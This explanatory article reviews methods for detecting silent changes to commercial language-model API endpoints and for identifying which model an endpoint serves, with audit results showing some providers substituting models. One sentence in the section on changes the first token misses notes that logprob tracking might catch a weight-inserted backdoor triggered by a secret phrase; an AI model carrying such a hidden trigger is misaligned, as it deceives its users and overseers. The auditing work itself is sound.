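A test with an AUC above 0.9 can still miss many changes if false alarms have to be rare. Suppose the AUC is 0.915 and the test statistic is normally distributed with equal variance for the changed and unchanged models. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test would detect the change only about 62% of the time. An hourly monitor needs a much lower false-positive rate, so it would detect the change even less often unless it collected more responses.

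### Why LoRA is harder to detect

All three methods struggled with LoRA. The likely reason is that the LoRA updates were far smaller than regular ones. Chauvin and colleagues measured the distance between the original and fine-tuned weights of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest of the five models:

| Training steps | LoRA | Regular fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 3,000 |
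| 16 | $9.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1,400 |
| 256 | $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$ | 250 |

After 256 steps, LoRA had moved the weights about as far as regular fine-tuning did in one.

The paper's explanation is geometric. Any update to a weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces with sizes $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and its length is $\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$. The LoRA updates in TinyChange have rank 8, so they have at most eight pieces. If LoRA roughly reproduces the eight largest pieces of the regular update, the LoRA update must be shorter because it lacks the remaining pieces.

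This can only be a small part of the explanation. No weight matrix in this model's layers has more than 896 pieces, and the eight largest contribute at least 8/896 of the squared length. Dropping the others therefore shortens an update by a factor of at most 11, not 3,000. The training setup probably explains much of the rest. The team applied LoRA only to the attention layers, and one of LoRA's two matrices usually starts at zero, which makes the first updates very small. They also used the same low learning rate for both methods, though practitioners usually choose a higher one for LoRA. Real LoRA updates may therefore be easier to detect than the benchmark results indicate.

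### The study of 189 endpoints

Because one-token requests cost so little, Chauvin and colleagues could send the prompt "x" every hour to 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses.

They applied thresholds to $S$ directly instead of computing a p-value. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses with the 24 before them, roughly the last day against the day before. They reported a change if $S$ was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean over 100 samples and was also above 1.0. The first condition avoids false alarms on endpoints that always fluctuate a lot. The second filters out small shifts on very steady endpoints.

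An $S$ of 1.0 is a big change, in which the average token on the list becomes about 2.7 times more or less likely. The rule would not flag the shift of 0.25 in the worked example, however steady the endpoint had been. It could also miss a large change that a provider introduced gradually. If a provider moved its traffic to a new model evenly over two weeks, each day would differ from the day before by only a fourteenth of the total shift.

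The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints:

| Provider | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint-year | Endpoints | Endpoint-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 0.8 | 71 | 13.0 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 2.2 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Nebius | 7 | 0.9 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 1.9 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 2 | 1.3 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 1.0 | 4 | 1.1 |
| xAI | 1 | 0.4 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
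| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there were at most 35 separate events.

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the suspected changes, even though users might expect a model with published weights to stay the same. This is partly because most of the endpoints in the study served open-weight models. If the Azure, xAI and OpenAI endpoints were the closed ones, open-weight models had 34 changes in 31.5 endpoint-years and closed models had three in 11.3, so the rate for open-weight models was still about four times as high. The difference may be due more to the companies that host open-weight models than to the models themselves.

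Chauvin and colleagues had no ground truth, so they could not check how many of the 37 were real changes to a model, or how many changes they missed. One alarm, on a Chutes endpoint, was probably superficial. The tokens in the list changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change in how the server converted tokens to text. On a Crusoe endpoint for DeepSeek R1, by contrast, a different token became the most probable.

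The team asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Changes that the first token doesn't show

Logprob tracking cannot detect a change that leaves the first token's logprobs unchanged. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which might not affect the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare, because most realistic changes involve the weights. By the same reasoning, the test might catch a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, since inserting it probably required altering the weights.

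The test can also miss more ordinary changes, such as those to decoding settings. The paper defines logprobs at temperature 1, whatever temperature the server uses to pick a token. On an API that follows this definition, a provider could halve the temperature without affecting the test, although the Hamming MMD test reliably detects such a drop. Models that reason before they answer can cause a different problem. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) found two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid the reasoning, so a tester never saw the first token the model produced.

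### Which APIs still return logprobs

The biggest limitation is access to logprobs. In 2025, 164 of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that answered a request (23%) returned them.

Access to log probabilities has since become worse for the leading closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 returned up to 20 logprobs per token, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned up to 20, but Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has never offered it for Claude. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked whether the gap was a bug and was told it was intended. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to remove logprob settings from their requests.

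Open-weight models are more likely to offer logprobs, because common software for running the models can return these values if the host allows it. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists DeepSeek's own API and Cloudflare's endpoint for Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as offering up to 20. The same list includes Gemini, so documentation alone is not reliable. OpenRouter lets users filter models by supported settings, which narrows the search, but only a trial request shows whether an endpoint returns logprobs.

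Developers of closed models have a reason to withhold logprobs, which researchers have used to recover proprietary details of commercial models, including hidden layer size. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin asks providers to return logprobs at least for open-weight models and models behind the frontier, where he sees no threat of theft.

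## Prompts on which two tokens are tied

The choice of prompt matters much more when an endpoint returns only text than when it also returns logprobs. In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Chauvin and colleagues show that the most useful prompts, which they call border inputs, are those on which two or more tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), sends very short prompts at a temperature at or near zero, reads one token of each answer and checks whether the ties still hold.

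### How a tie magnifies a small change

On most prompts, a temperature near zero hides small changes to the model. In the coin-toss example, suppose an update narrows the 1.39 gap between the two logits by 0.05. At a temperature of 0.01, the probability of "tails" rises from about $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-58}$, so the tester still sees only "heads".

Now suppose the two logits were equal, and the same update raised "tails" 0.05 above "heads". At a temperature of 0.01, the share of "tails" would jump from 50% to 99.3%, a change that would be obvious from ten answers before the update and ten after. At a temperature of 1, the share would rise only to 51.2%, and a tester would need about 25,000 answers from before the update and as many from after to detect the change with 80% power. The method therefore needs both a tie and a low temperature.

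### The signal-to-noise ratio

The theory starts with a small change to the model's weights, from $\theta$ to $\theta + \epsilon h$, where $h$ is a vector of length 1 that gives the direction of the change and $\epsilon$ is its size. Let $p$ be the list of probabilities for the first token of the answer, leaving out one token because the probabilities add up to 1. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which each probability changes with each weight. To a first approximation, the change in weights shifts the probabilities by $\epsilon J h$, which is the signal.

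The noise comes from sampling. After $n$ answers, the observed token frequencies vary around $p$ with covariance $F/n$, where $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. Comparing the signal with the noise gives a single number:

$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = h^\top J^\top F^{-1} J h$$

Chauvin and colleagues prove that this number sets the limit for every test. Even the best possible test, which knows both the old and the new distribution, misses the change with a probability that approaches

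$$\Phi\big(Q_\alpha - \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\text{SNR}(h)\big)$$

as $n$ grows and the change shrinks in step with $1/\sqrt{n}$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $Q_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% false-positive rate. To reach 80% power, $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\text{SNR}$ must be about 2.5, so doubling the signal-to-noise ratio cuts the number of queries to a quarter.

The tester can't choose $h$ or $\epsilon$, but can choose the prompt and the temperature. To see what temperature does, let $\delta_i$ be the rate at which the update moves the logit of token $i$. This rate doesn't depend on the temperature. The paper's formula for a language model then amounts to

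$$\text{SNR}^2(h) = \frac{\text{Var}_{i \sim p}(\delta_i)}{T^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of the logit shifts, with each token weighted by its probability. If only two tokens matter, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it equals $p_1 p_2 (\delta_1 - \delta_2)^2$. Cooling the model shrinks the denominator, but it can also shrink the numerator by concentrating the probability on one token. The following values of $\text{SNR}^2$ are for two tokens with $\delta_1 - \delta_2 = 1$:

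| Temperature | Exact tie | Logit gap of 0.01 | Logit gap of 1.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 25 | 0.00009 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 1,966 | Practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 45 | Practically 0 |

The paper's main theorem describes the limit as the temperature goes to zero. With a unique top token, the ratio goes to zero because the runner-up's probability shrinks exponentially, much faster than $1/T^2$ grows. With a tie, the tied tokens stay equally likely and the ratio goes to infinity. The middle column shows that a near-tie behaves like an exact tie only until the temperature falls well below the gap.

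The second half of the theorem requires the update to move the tied logits by different amounts, which the paper shows it does for almost every direction $h$. The theory also assumes that the answers are independent and that the probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, and it covers only small changes. A large change can replace the top token on an ordinary prompt, which a tester would see even at temperature zero. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a new system prompt, which changes the input instead of the weights, but a new system prompt would probably break most ties too.

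### Why ties occur

Chauvin and colleagues give two reasons why exact ties between logits are common, although logits with unlimited precision would almost never be equal.

Rounding can make two close logits equal. In bfloat16, a widely used 16-bit format, the representable numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so logits of 19.97 and 20.03 both become 20. Logits also fluctuate from request to request, as logprobs do. If two logits are close enough, this fluctuation can put one token ahead on some requests and the other ahead on the rest, so the answers vary even at a temperature of exactly zero.

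In a survey of 93 endpoints, with 1,000 prompts each, the team found at least one border input on 62% of endpoints at temperature zero, but on about 80% at temperatures just above it. The team suspects that providers hard-code some behavior at zero, although Chauvin wrote in his blog post that this should not cause such a jump. A common shortcut could explain part of the difference. At exactly zero, software often skips the random draw and picks the token with the highest logit, resolving an exact tie the same way every time. At a tiny positive temperature, it would draw at random between the tied tokens, so ties due to rounding would show up only above zero.

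### Finding the ties

B3IT needs no knowledge of the model, only patience:

1. Send each candidate prompt three times at the lowest available temperature.
2. Keep the prompts that produce more than one distinct first token, and stop when there are enough.
3. Send each of these prompts 50 more times and save the answers as the reference sample.
4. To check for a change, send the same prompts a few times each and compare the new answers with the reference.

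The candidates are strings that a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, encodes in as few tokens as possible. The team drew them from 11 tokenizers used by 47 models. For models with an unknown tokenizer, such as Claude, they began with the strings that are short tokens in the largest number of known tokenizers.

Three tries per candidate is a compromise between finding more ties and sending fewer requests. A prompt with a fifty-fifty tie gives two different answers within two tries 50% of the time, within three tries 75% of the time and within four tries 87.5% of the time. But most candidates have no tie, and extra tries on those are wasted. If a share $f$ of the candidates are ties and the tester moves on from a candidate as soon as two answers differ, finding one tie takes $4/f$ requests on average with up to two tries per candidate and $4/f - 2/3$ with up to three.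 At $f = 1\%$, the averages are 400 and 399 requests, so the third try saves very little, though it finds more of the ties in a limited list. A fourth try would raise the average to 456 requests, and it lowers the average only if more than three-quarters of the candidates are ties.

This calculation assumes that the two tied tokens are equally likely. A prompt that gives one token 95% of the time and another 5% of the time still passes the screening on about one attempt in seven. The 50 reference answers show how balanced each tie is.

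### How often the strict rule goes wrong

In its simplest form, the test compares the set of tokens in the reference with the set of tokens in the new answers, and raises an alarm if they differ. The analysis assumes that the model picks each of $k$ tied tokens equally often. A sample of $n$ answers then lacks at least one of those tokens with a probability of at most

$$m(n) = k\left(\frac{k-1}{k}\right)^{n}$$

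If nothing has changed, the two sets can differ only when one of the samples lacks a tied token. Let $m(n)$ be the probability that a sample of $n$ answers lacks one. With $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones, the probability of a false alarm is then at most $m(n_1) + m(n_2)$. For two tied tokens and 50 reference answers, $m(n_1)$ is negligible, at about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, so the bound is approximately $m(n_2) = 2^{1-n_2}$, the chance that all the new answers agree. This is 25% with three new answers and 0.2% with ten.

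The paper's pseudocode raises an alarm if any one of the prompts fails, so the errors accumulate when the tester uses several. The table gives the probability of a false alarm if the reference contains all the tied tokens:

| New answers per prompt | Two tied tokens, one prompt | Two tied tokens, five prompts | Three tied tokens, one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 76% | 78% |
| 5 | 6% | 28% | 38% |
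| 10 | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |

Missed changes are much rarer, at least in the case the theory treats as typical, where a two-way tie collapses and the model always gives the same one of the two tokens. The test misses this change only if the other token never appeared in the 50 reference answers, which has probability $2^{-50}$.

No other test could do much better here. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, with $n$ answers on each side, the false-alarm and miss probabilities of any test add up to at least $2^{-(n+1)}$. The strict rule's total is at most ten times this bound, and four more answers on each side are enough to offset that factor of ten.

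However, a collapse may be incomplete. If an update shifts a tie from 50–50 to 90–10, ten new answers still have a 65% chance of including both tokens, in which case the strict rule detects no change. Collecting more answers reduces false alarms but makes this kind of miss more likely, because the rule checks only whether both tokens appear, not how often.

### Averaging total variation distance

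For their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues replaced the strict rule with total variation distance, which does take frequencies into account:

$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - Q(v)|$$

$P(v)$ is the share of token $v$ in the reference sample, and $Q(v)$ is its share in the new answers. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the samples have no token in common. Suppose the reference sample contains 25 "A" and 25 "B". Three new answers split two to one between "A" and "B" give a distance of 0.17, three that are all "A" or all "B" give 0.5, and three that are all "C" give 1.

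The paper's stated reason for the switch is that an ROC curve requires a score with an adjustable threshold, and the strict rule gives only yes or no. The distance also penalizes lopsided ties less. If the reference split is 80–20, three new answers will all be the same about half the time, which triggers an alarm under the strict rule, but the distance in those cases is usually only 0.2.

The test statistic is the average distance over five prompts, with three new answers to each. If all the ties are perfectly balanced and nothing has changed, the average reaches 0.5 only when the three answers to each prompt are identical, which happens once in 1,024 checks. If all five ties have collapsed, it reaches 0.5 every time. In this idealized case, using five prompts instead of one lowers the false-alarm rate from 25% to 0.1%.

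In theory, fifteen answers to a single prompt would do even better. But a real update may move both tied logits about equally on one prompt, leaving the tie nearly intact, though it is unlikely to do that on five different prompts. In the team's experiments, ten answers to each of five prompts worked better than 50 answers to one.

### Results on known changes

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on a version of TinyChange with even smaller alterations than before, such as pruning one weight in a million. They screened 20,000 prompts on each of nine models and found between 105 and 1,182 border inputs per model, or 0.5% to 6% of the prompts. On OLMo 2 7B, the first token was the same for every prompt, so they used the second.

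With five prompts and three new answers to each, B3IT reached an average ROC AUC of 0.9. The best other text-only method, the MMD test at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at thirty times the cost. Logprob tracking scored slightly higher than B3IT. The comparison seems fair to the older methods, because each was tested with many settings and given 50 reference answers per prompt.

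B3IT's AUC was 0.87 after one step of fine-tuning, the smallest amount in the benchmark. Under the same assumptions as in the logprob example, B3IT would detect about half of such changes at a 5% false-positive rate. This is a strong result for fifteen one-token answers, but a tester who wants to catch every one-step update would need more. The experiments also had to simulate a busy server's traffic to produce the fluctuations that make ties visible, and a provider's real traffic may produce more or fewer of them.

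### Results on commercial endpoints

In a larger survey of 131 endpoints, the team found border inputs on 73% with 1,000 prompts each and on 76% with 2,000. Including reasoning endpoints in the search raised the share to 78%. The full version of the test needs five border inputs, and 69% of the endpoints had that many.

Most of the failures in the survey of 93 endpoints came from 18 that returned an empty string to every prompt, mostly because a reasoning model reached the output limit before finishing its hidden reasoning. The other 75 all had a border input at some temperature. They included Anthropic's own endpoints for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which do not offer logprobs. However, almost 15,000 requests at temperature zero to Amazon Bedrock's endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no ties.

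The team found five border inputs at temperature zero on 54 of the 93 endpoints, then checked those endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Random sampling alone would almost never produce that pattern, but a lasting shift in how a server rounds or batches requests could. The rule can also miss a collapse to one token. If the reference split was 60–40 and the endpoint starts always returning the more common token, the distance is only 0.4.

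Eight endpoints changed by this standard, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, compared with 0.9 in the logprob study. Eight changes are too few to give a reliable rate, and the endpoints differed between the two studies. The logprob study also used a very high threshold, so it probably missed changes that B3IT would have caught.

One of the eight has a documented cause. According to Together AI's *Changelog* (2026), the company began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on January 29. The changelog describes the redirect as an upgrade within the same lineage "with compatible behavior". Chauvin and colleagues call the new model entirely different, and it has twice as many parameters. This confirms that B3IT can detect a replaced model on a live service, but many cruder tests would have detected this replacement too.

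Two more of the changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324, on endpoints from Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together AI had begun redirecting that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on January 23, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two providers may have made a similar swap. Together AI's changelog is weak evidence of what other companies did. The remaining five changes have no public explanation.

### When the tester needs new prompts

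A border input is specific to one endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues tested whether a border input on one endpoint is more likely than other prompts to be a border input on another. The odds were only 1.07 times as high between endpoints for different models, and 2.4 times as high between different providers of the same model. If 1% of all prompts are border inputs on an endpoint, one found on another provider's endpoint for the same model has only about a 2.4% chance of being a border input there.

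For the same reason, B3IT is poorly suited to checking an endpoint against a trusted copy of the weights. Most prompts that produce a tie on the tester's machine would not produce one on the provider's, even if both ran the same model. The method is better suited to comparing an endpoint's current outputs with its earlier ones.

After a real change, many of the old prompts will have one clearly most likely token and will no longer reveal small updates. The tester then has to search for new border inputs and collect a new reference sample. The search is not a great burden, since it took fewer than 1,500 requests on most commercial endpoints. The old prompts are still worth keeping, because their ties should return if the provider reverses the change.

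*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids the search by using the same fixed prompts on every endpoint before and after a change. Its system needs 800 short requests per check, whereas B3IT needs 15, so on an endpoint that rarely changes, B3IT soon uses fewer requests in total despite its extra setup.

The trade-off is different for services that resell access to other companies' models and often switch suppliers. *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, left B3IT and logprob tracking out of its comparison because a reseller's endpoint may never provide a stable history of the model the reseller claims to serve.

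## Identifying which model is answering

Someone who buys access through a reseller may have no earlier answers to compare with, but can still test which known model the endpoint's answers most resemble. This requires a fingerprint, or profile of characteristic outputs, for each candidate model.

A fingerprint has to ignore much of what a change test is built to catch. B3IT works because a tiny change to the weights breaks its ties. A fingerprint that broke as easily would not recognize the same model on another company's servers. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, describe a good identifying prompt $q$ by two properties. Let $v(q)$ be the answer of model $v$, let $s(v(q))$ be its answer under configuration $s$ (the system prompt, the temperature and so on), and let $d$ measure the difference between two answers. The tester wants

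$$\mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(v(q),\, v'(q))\big] \text{ large} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(v(q)),\, s'(v(q)))\big] \text{ small}$$

Answers used to identify a model should differ between models but stay similar however a given model is configured. For change detection, answers should also differ between configurations, because a new system prompt is one of the changes the test is meant to detect.

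What counts as the same model depends on the purpose. A developer looking for stolen copies wants a fingerprint that survives fine-tuning, quantization and new prompts. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a basic requirement. A regulator who has tested a model's safety under one system prompt may want to recognize only that exact setup. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a fingerprint designed for this purpose.

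### Three forms of the task

In closed-set identification, the tester assumes that the true model is in the library, so the method always returns a model from it. In open-set identification, the tester doesn't assume this, and the method can also return "none of these". In verification, the tester accepts or rejects a claim that the endpoint serves one particular model.

Accuracy figures for the three tasks are not comparable. A random guess is right 1.1% of the time when identifying one of 94 candidates and 50% of the time in verification. Closed-set figures also exclude cases where the true model is not in the library.

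### Counting one-word answers

*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models from their answers to 96 questions such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models agree on many of the answers, but a model that departs from the consensus, for example by saying "petrichor" where most say "lavender", tends to repeat its unusual answer.

To build the library, Parikh put each question to 94 models about eight times through OpenRouter, at temperature 1 and with no system prompt, and counted the answers after merging plurals and spelling variants. A set of new answers, each an answer $a$ to a question $c$, then gets a score under every model $m$:

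$$\sum_{(c,a)} \ln \frac{n_m(c,a) + 0.1}{N_m(c) + 0.1\,V_c}$$

Here $n_m(c,a)$ is how often the model gave that answer in the library, $N_m(c)$ is how often it answered the question, and $V_c$ is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The fraction estimates the probability that the model gives the answer. Without the added 0.1, an answer the model had never given before would have probability zero, and a single such answer would rule the model out. The method names the model with the highest score.

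Suppose the library has eight answers per question from models A and B, and nine different answers to each question across all models. Then $V_c = 10$ and the denominator is 9. The endpoint returns "petrichor", "blue" and "robin".

| Question | New answer | Count for A | Count for B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a smell | petrichor | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | ln(1.1/9) = −2.1 | ln(0.1/9) = −4.5 |
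| Name a color | blue | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | ln(6.1/9) = −0.4 | ln(8.1/9) = −0.1 |
| Name a bird | robin | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | ln(3.1/9) = −1.1 | ln(5.1/9) = −0.6 |
| Total | | | | −3.6 | −5.2 |

The method identifies the model as A. The difference of 1.6 means A was about five times as likely as B to produce these three answers, even though B outputs "blue" and "robin" more often.

To measure accuracy, Parikh repeatedly held back two of each model's eight answers per question and built the library from the other six:

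| Questions | Exact model, one answer each | Exact model, two answers each | Right family, one answer each | Right family, two answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 53.0% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 68.0% | 63.6% | 76.2% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 90.7% | 84.9% | 94.1% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.9% | 96.0% | 99.1% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 98.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The total number of answers matters most, though forty questions asked once do slightly better than twenty asked twice. Choosing the questions well also helps when collecting few answers. Ten selected questions with two answers each reached 81%, compared with 67.5% for ten random ones. This advantage may shrink on new models because Parikh selected the questions for these 94 models.

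Testing the method on answers collected in the same runs as the library could overstate its accuracy. On a later day, 14 of the models answered 31 questions twice each, and the method identified them 98% of the time. Adding a one-line system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 points, depending on the prompt and the number of questions. Parikh also ran a blinded test on a second host, DeepInfra, which served ten of the models under random code names. The method identified all ten from the full set of questions and eight from the best twenty questions. With only ten models, the 95% interval for accuracy on the full set is 69% to 100%. The hosts were also not entirely separate, because OpenRouter sends some traffic to DeepInfra and may have done so while Parikh was building the library.

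### An audit of 96 endpoints

In October 2026, Parikh applied the method to OpenRouter, pinning one provider at a time and asking every question four times. The audit cost $7.20 and scored 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the advertised model.

For the other four, the table gives the closest match, the rank of the claimed model among the 94 candidates, and the margin by which the claimed model's score fell below the best score. The margin is an average per question, in natural-log units. For comparison, the 92 matching endpoints had a median margin of +1.6.

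| Claimed model | Closest match | Rank of claimed model | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | −7.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | −2.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | −0.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | −0.25 |

The Llama 4 Maverick endpoint was almost certainly serving Gemma 4, a Google model. Two of its three answers to a question about its name gave the name Gemma 4, and the billed token counts matched Gemma 4's. The provider told Parikh that the endpoint served Meta's official release. By October 20, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint.

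The Kimi K2.5 mismatch probably comes from the reasoning setting. The mismatched endpoint answered without reasoning, while other providers' endpoints for the model reasoned on every call. When Parikh turned reasoning off on those endpoints, all three that gave usable answers also matched Kimi K2, an earlier model that does not reason. However, the answers alone cannot rule out that the provider was serving Kimi K2.

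Parikh could not resolve the other two cases. Mistral runs the Mistral endpoint itself and might be serving a newer release under the old name or adding hidden text to each prompt. The DeepSeek endpoint's closest match changed from Qwen 3.8 27B to Grok 4.5 four days later, so neither match is good evidence of which model was answering, though the claimed model was not the closest match in any run.

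Parikh had let OpenRouter choose the providers for the library, so a model's profile could include answers from the endpoints under suspicion, which might have affected these results. About 17% of the Mistral Small 3.2 profile came from the mismatched endpoint. Parikh therefore scored the endpoints again, replacing the claimed model's profile with answers from other endpoints that had matched. All four mismatches remained, and 90 of the 91 matching endpoints that could be rechecked still matched.

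A match is weak evidence that an endpoint serves the model faithfully. Several of the 92 endpoints openly use 4-bit weights. Parikh also used a permutation test to compare each endpoint's answers with those of other providers serving the same model. Twenty-two endpoints differed significantly, but 18 of these still matched the claimed model. Those 18 may have differed in settings such as reasoning, which a change test should detect but a fingerprint should mostly tolerate.

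### Verifying one claimed identity

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, also uses very short answers but measures the distance between distributions. The prompts ask for things like a random number, a favorite color or a coin flip. Each of the ten tasks is written in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 prompts. Bruckner sampled 165 models on OpenRouter, usually 30 times per prompt at temperature 1, at a total cost of $34.44.

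The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_a Q(a)\log_2\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If one model always returns 42 as its random number and another returns 42 half the time and 47 the other half, the divergence is 0.31.

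To verify a claim, the tester measures the divergence between the endpoint's answers and a trusted reference sample on each prompt, and accepts the claim if the average is at or below a threshold. Bruckner estimated the error rates by splitting each model's answers into halves. Comparing a model's two halves gave 165 true claims, and comparing halves of different models gave 27,060 false ones. The average divergence had a median of 0.14 for true claims and 0.46 for false ones. The averages for true claims are well above zero because a divergence computed from a few answers is biased upward, unlike the MMD estimate.

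A higher threshold rejects fewer honest claims but accepts more false ones. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were 7.3%. This equal error rate rose to 9.5% with 16 prompts, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one. A check with 16 prompts takes 240 one-word answers, 15 for each prompt.

An error rate of 7.3% may be acceptable for checking one suspicious endpoint, but in a large audit it can make most rejections wrong. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 endpoints, of which ten serve the wrong model. The test will catch about nine of the ten but also reject about 72 of the 990 that serve the right model, so only one rejection in nine will be correct. If errors were independent between checks, retesting the rejected endpoints would leave about nine with the wrong model and five with the right one. However, an endpoint wrongly rejected because of its serving software is likely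 to be rejected again. A tester with many endpoints should therefore require stronger evidence before rejecting any of them, even though some substitutions will then go undetected.

The real error rate could also be higher than 7.3%. Bruckner's honest claims compare answers from the same period and the same mix of providers. When the reference came from a different provider, the ROC AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. If the distances are normally distributed with equal variance, an AUC of 0.880 corresponds to an equal error rate of about 20%. The false claims also paired models at random. A provider trying to save money might instead substitute a smaller model from the same family as the one it advertises, which would be harder to detect.

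In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the distance was larger than in the closest 5% of false claims. Bruckner presents these differences as anomalies, not evidence of fraud, because updated weights, openly declared quantization or caching could explain them.

### Why likelihood works better with few answers

Parikh compared likelihood with two other ways of scoring the same answers, using 66 questions that every model had answered eight times. One picks the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in Bruckner's work. The other counts how many of the new answers match each model's most common answer to the question.

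| Scoring method | 40 questions, one answer each | 40 questions, two answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 92% | 97% |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 65% | 85% |
| Favorite answers | 76% | 85% |

The worked example shows how the simpler methods go wrong. Model A's favorites are "lavender", "blue" and "sparrow", and model B's are "lavender", "blue" and "robin". The new answers match two of B's favorites and only one of A's. B also has the lower average divergence, at 0.41 compared with 0.42 for A.

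Both methods give too little weight to "petrichor". With one new answer to a question, the divergence depends only on how often the model has given that answer before. It is 1 if the model has never given it and 0.72 if the model gave it once in eight times. This 0.28 gap is smaller than B's combined advantage on "blue" and "robin". In a likelihood comparison, A is 11 times as likely as B to say "petrichor", which outweighs B being 1.3 times as likely as A to say "blue" and 1.6 times as likely to say "robin".

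Divergence becomes more useful when the tester has 15 or 30 answers to each prompt, enough to estimate the whole distribution. It also suits verification, where there may be only one candidate model. A likelihood is hard to interpret without other candidates to compare it with, because a low value can mean only that the claimed model gives varied answers.

### Longer answers and hidden system prompts

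Many chatbots run on a model that their operator does not name, behind a long system prompt that users can't see. Pasquini and colleagues built LLMmap to identify the model in such cases. It sends eight queries, selected by a search from a pool of about 50, and a small neural network identifies the model from the full answers. The pool includes questions about the model's training, harmful requests that most models refuse in characteristic wording, and sentences that mix several languages. The network learned to ignore system prompts and sampling settings by training on many simulated applications. LLMmap identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

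LLMmap did much worse on the service-style system prompts used in *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026). The study ran 12 target models under 18 system prompts, many of them more than a thousand characters long, and each method had to pick the right model from 27 candidates. LLMmap was right 36.6% of the time, ZeroPrint, another fingerprinting method, 48.1%, and AdaptPrint 80.6%. Part of the difference arose because the older methods' reference fingerprints were collected only under a general system prompt. When the references came from the other system prompts and there were only 12 candidates, ZeroPrint reached 78.2% and AdaptPrint 87.0%.

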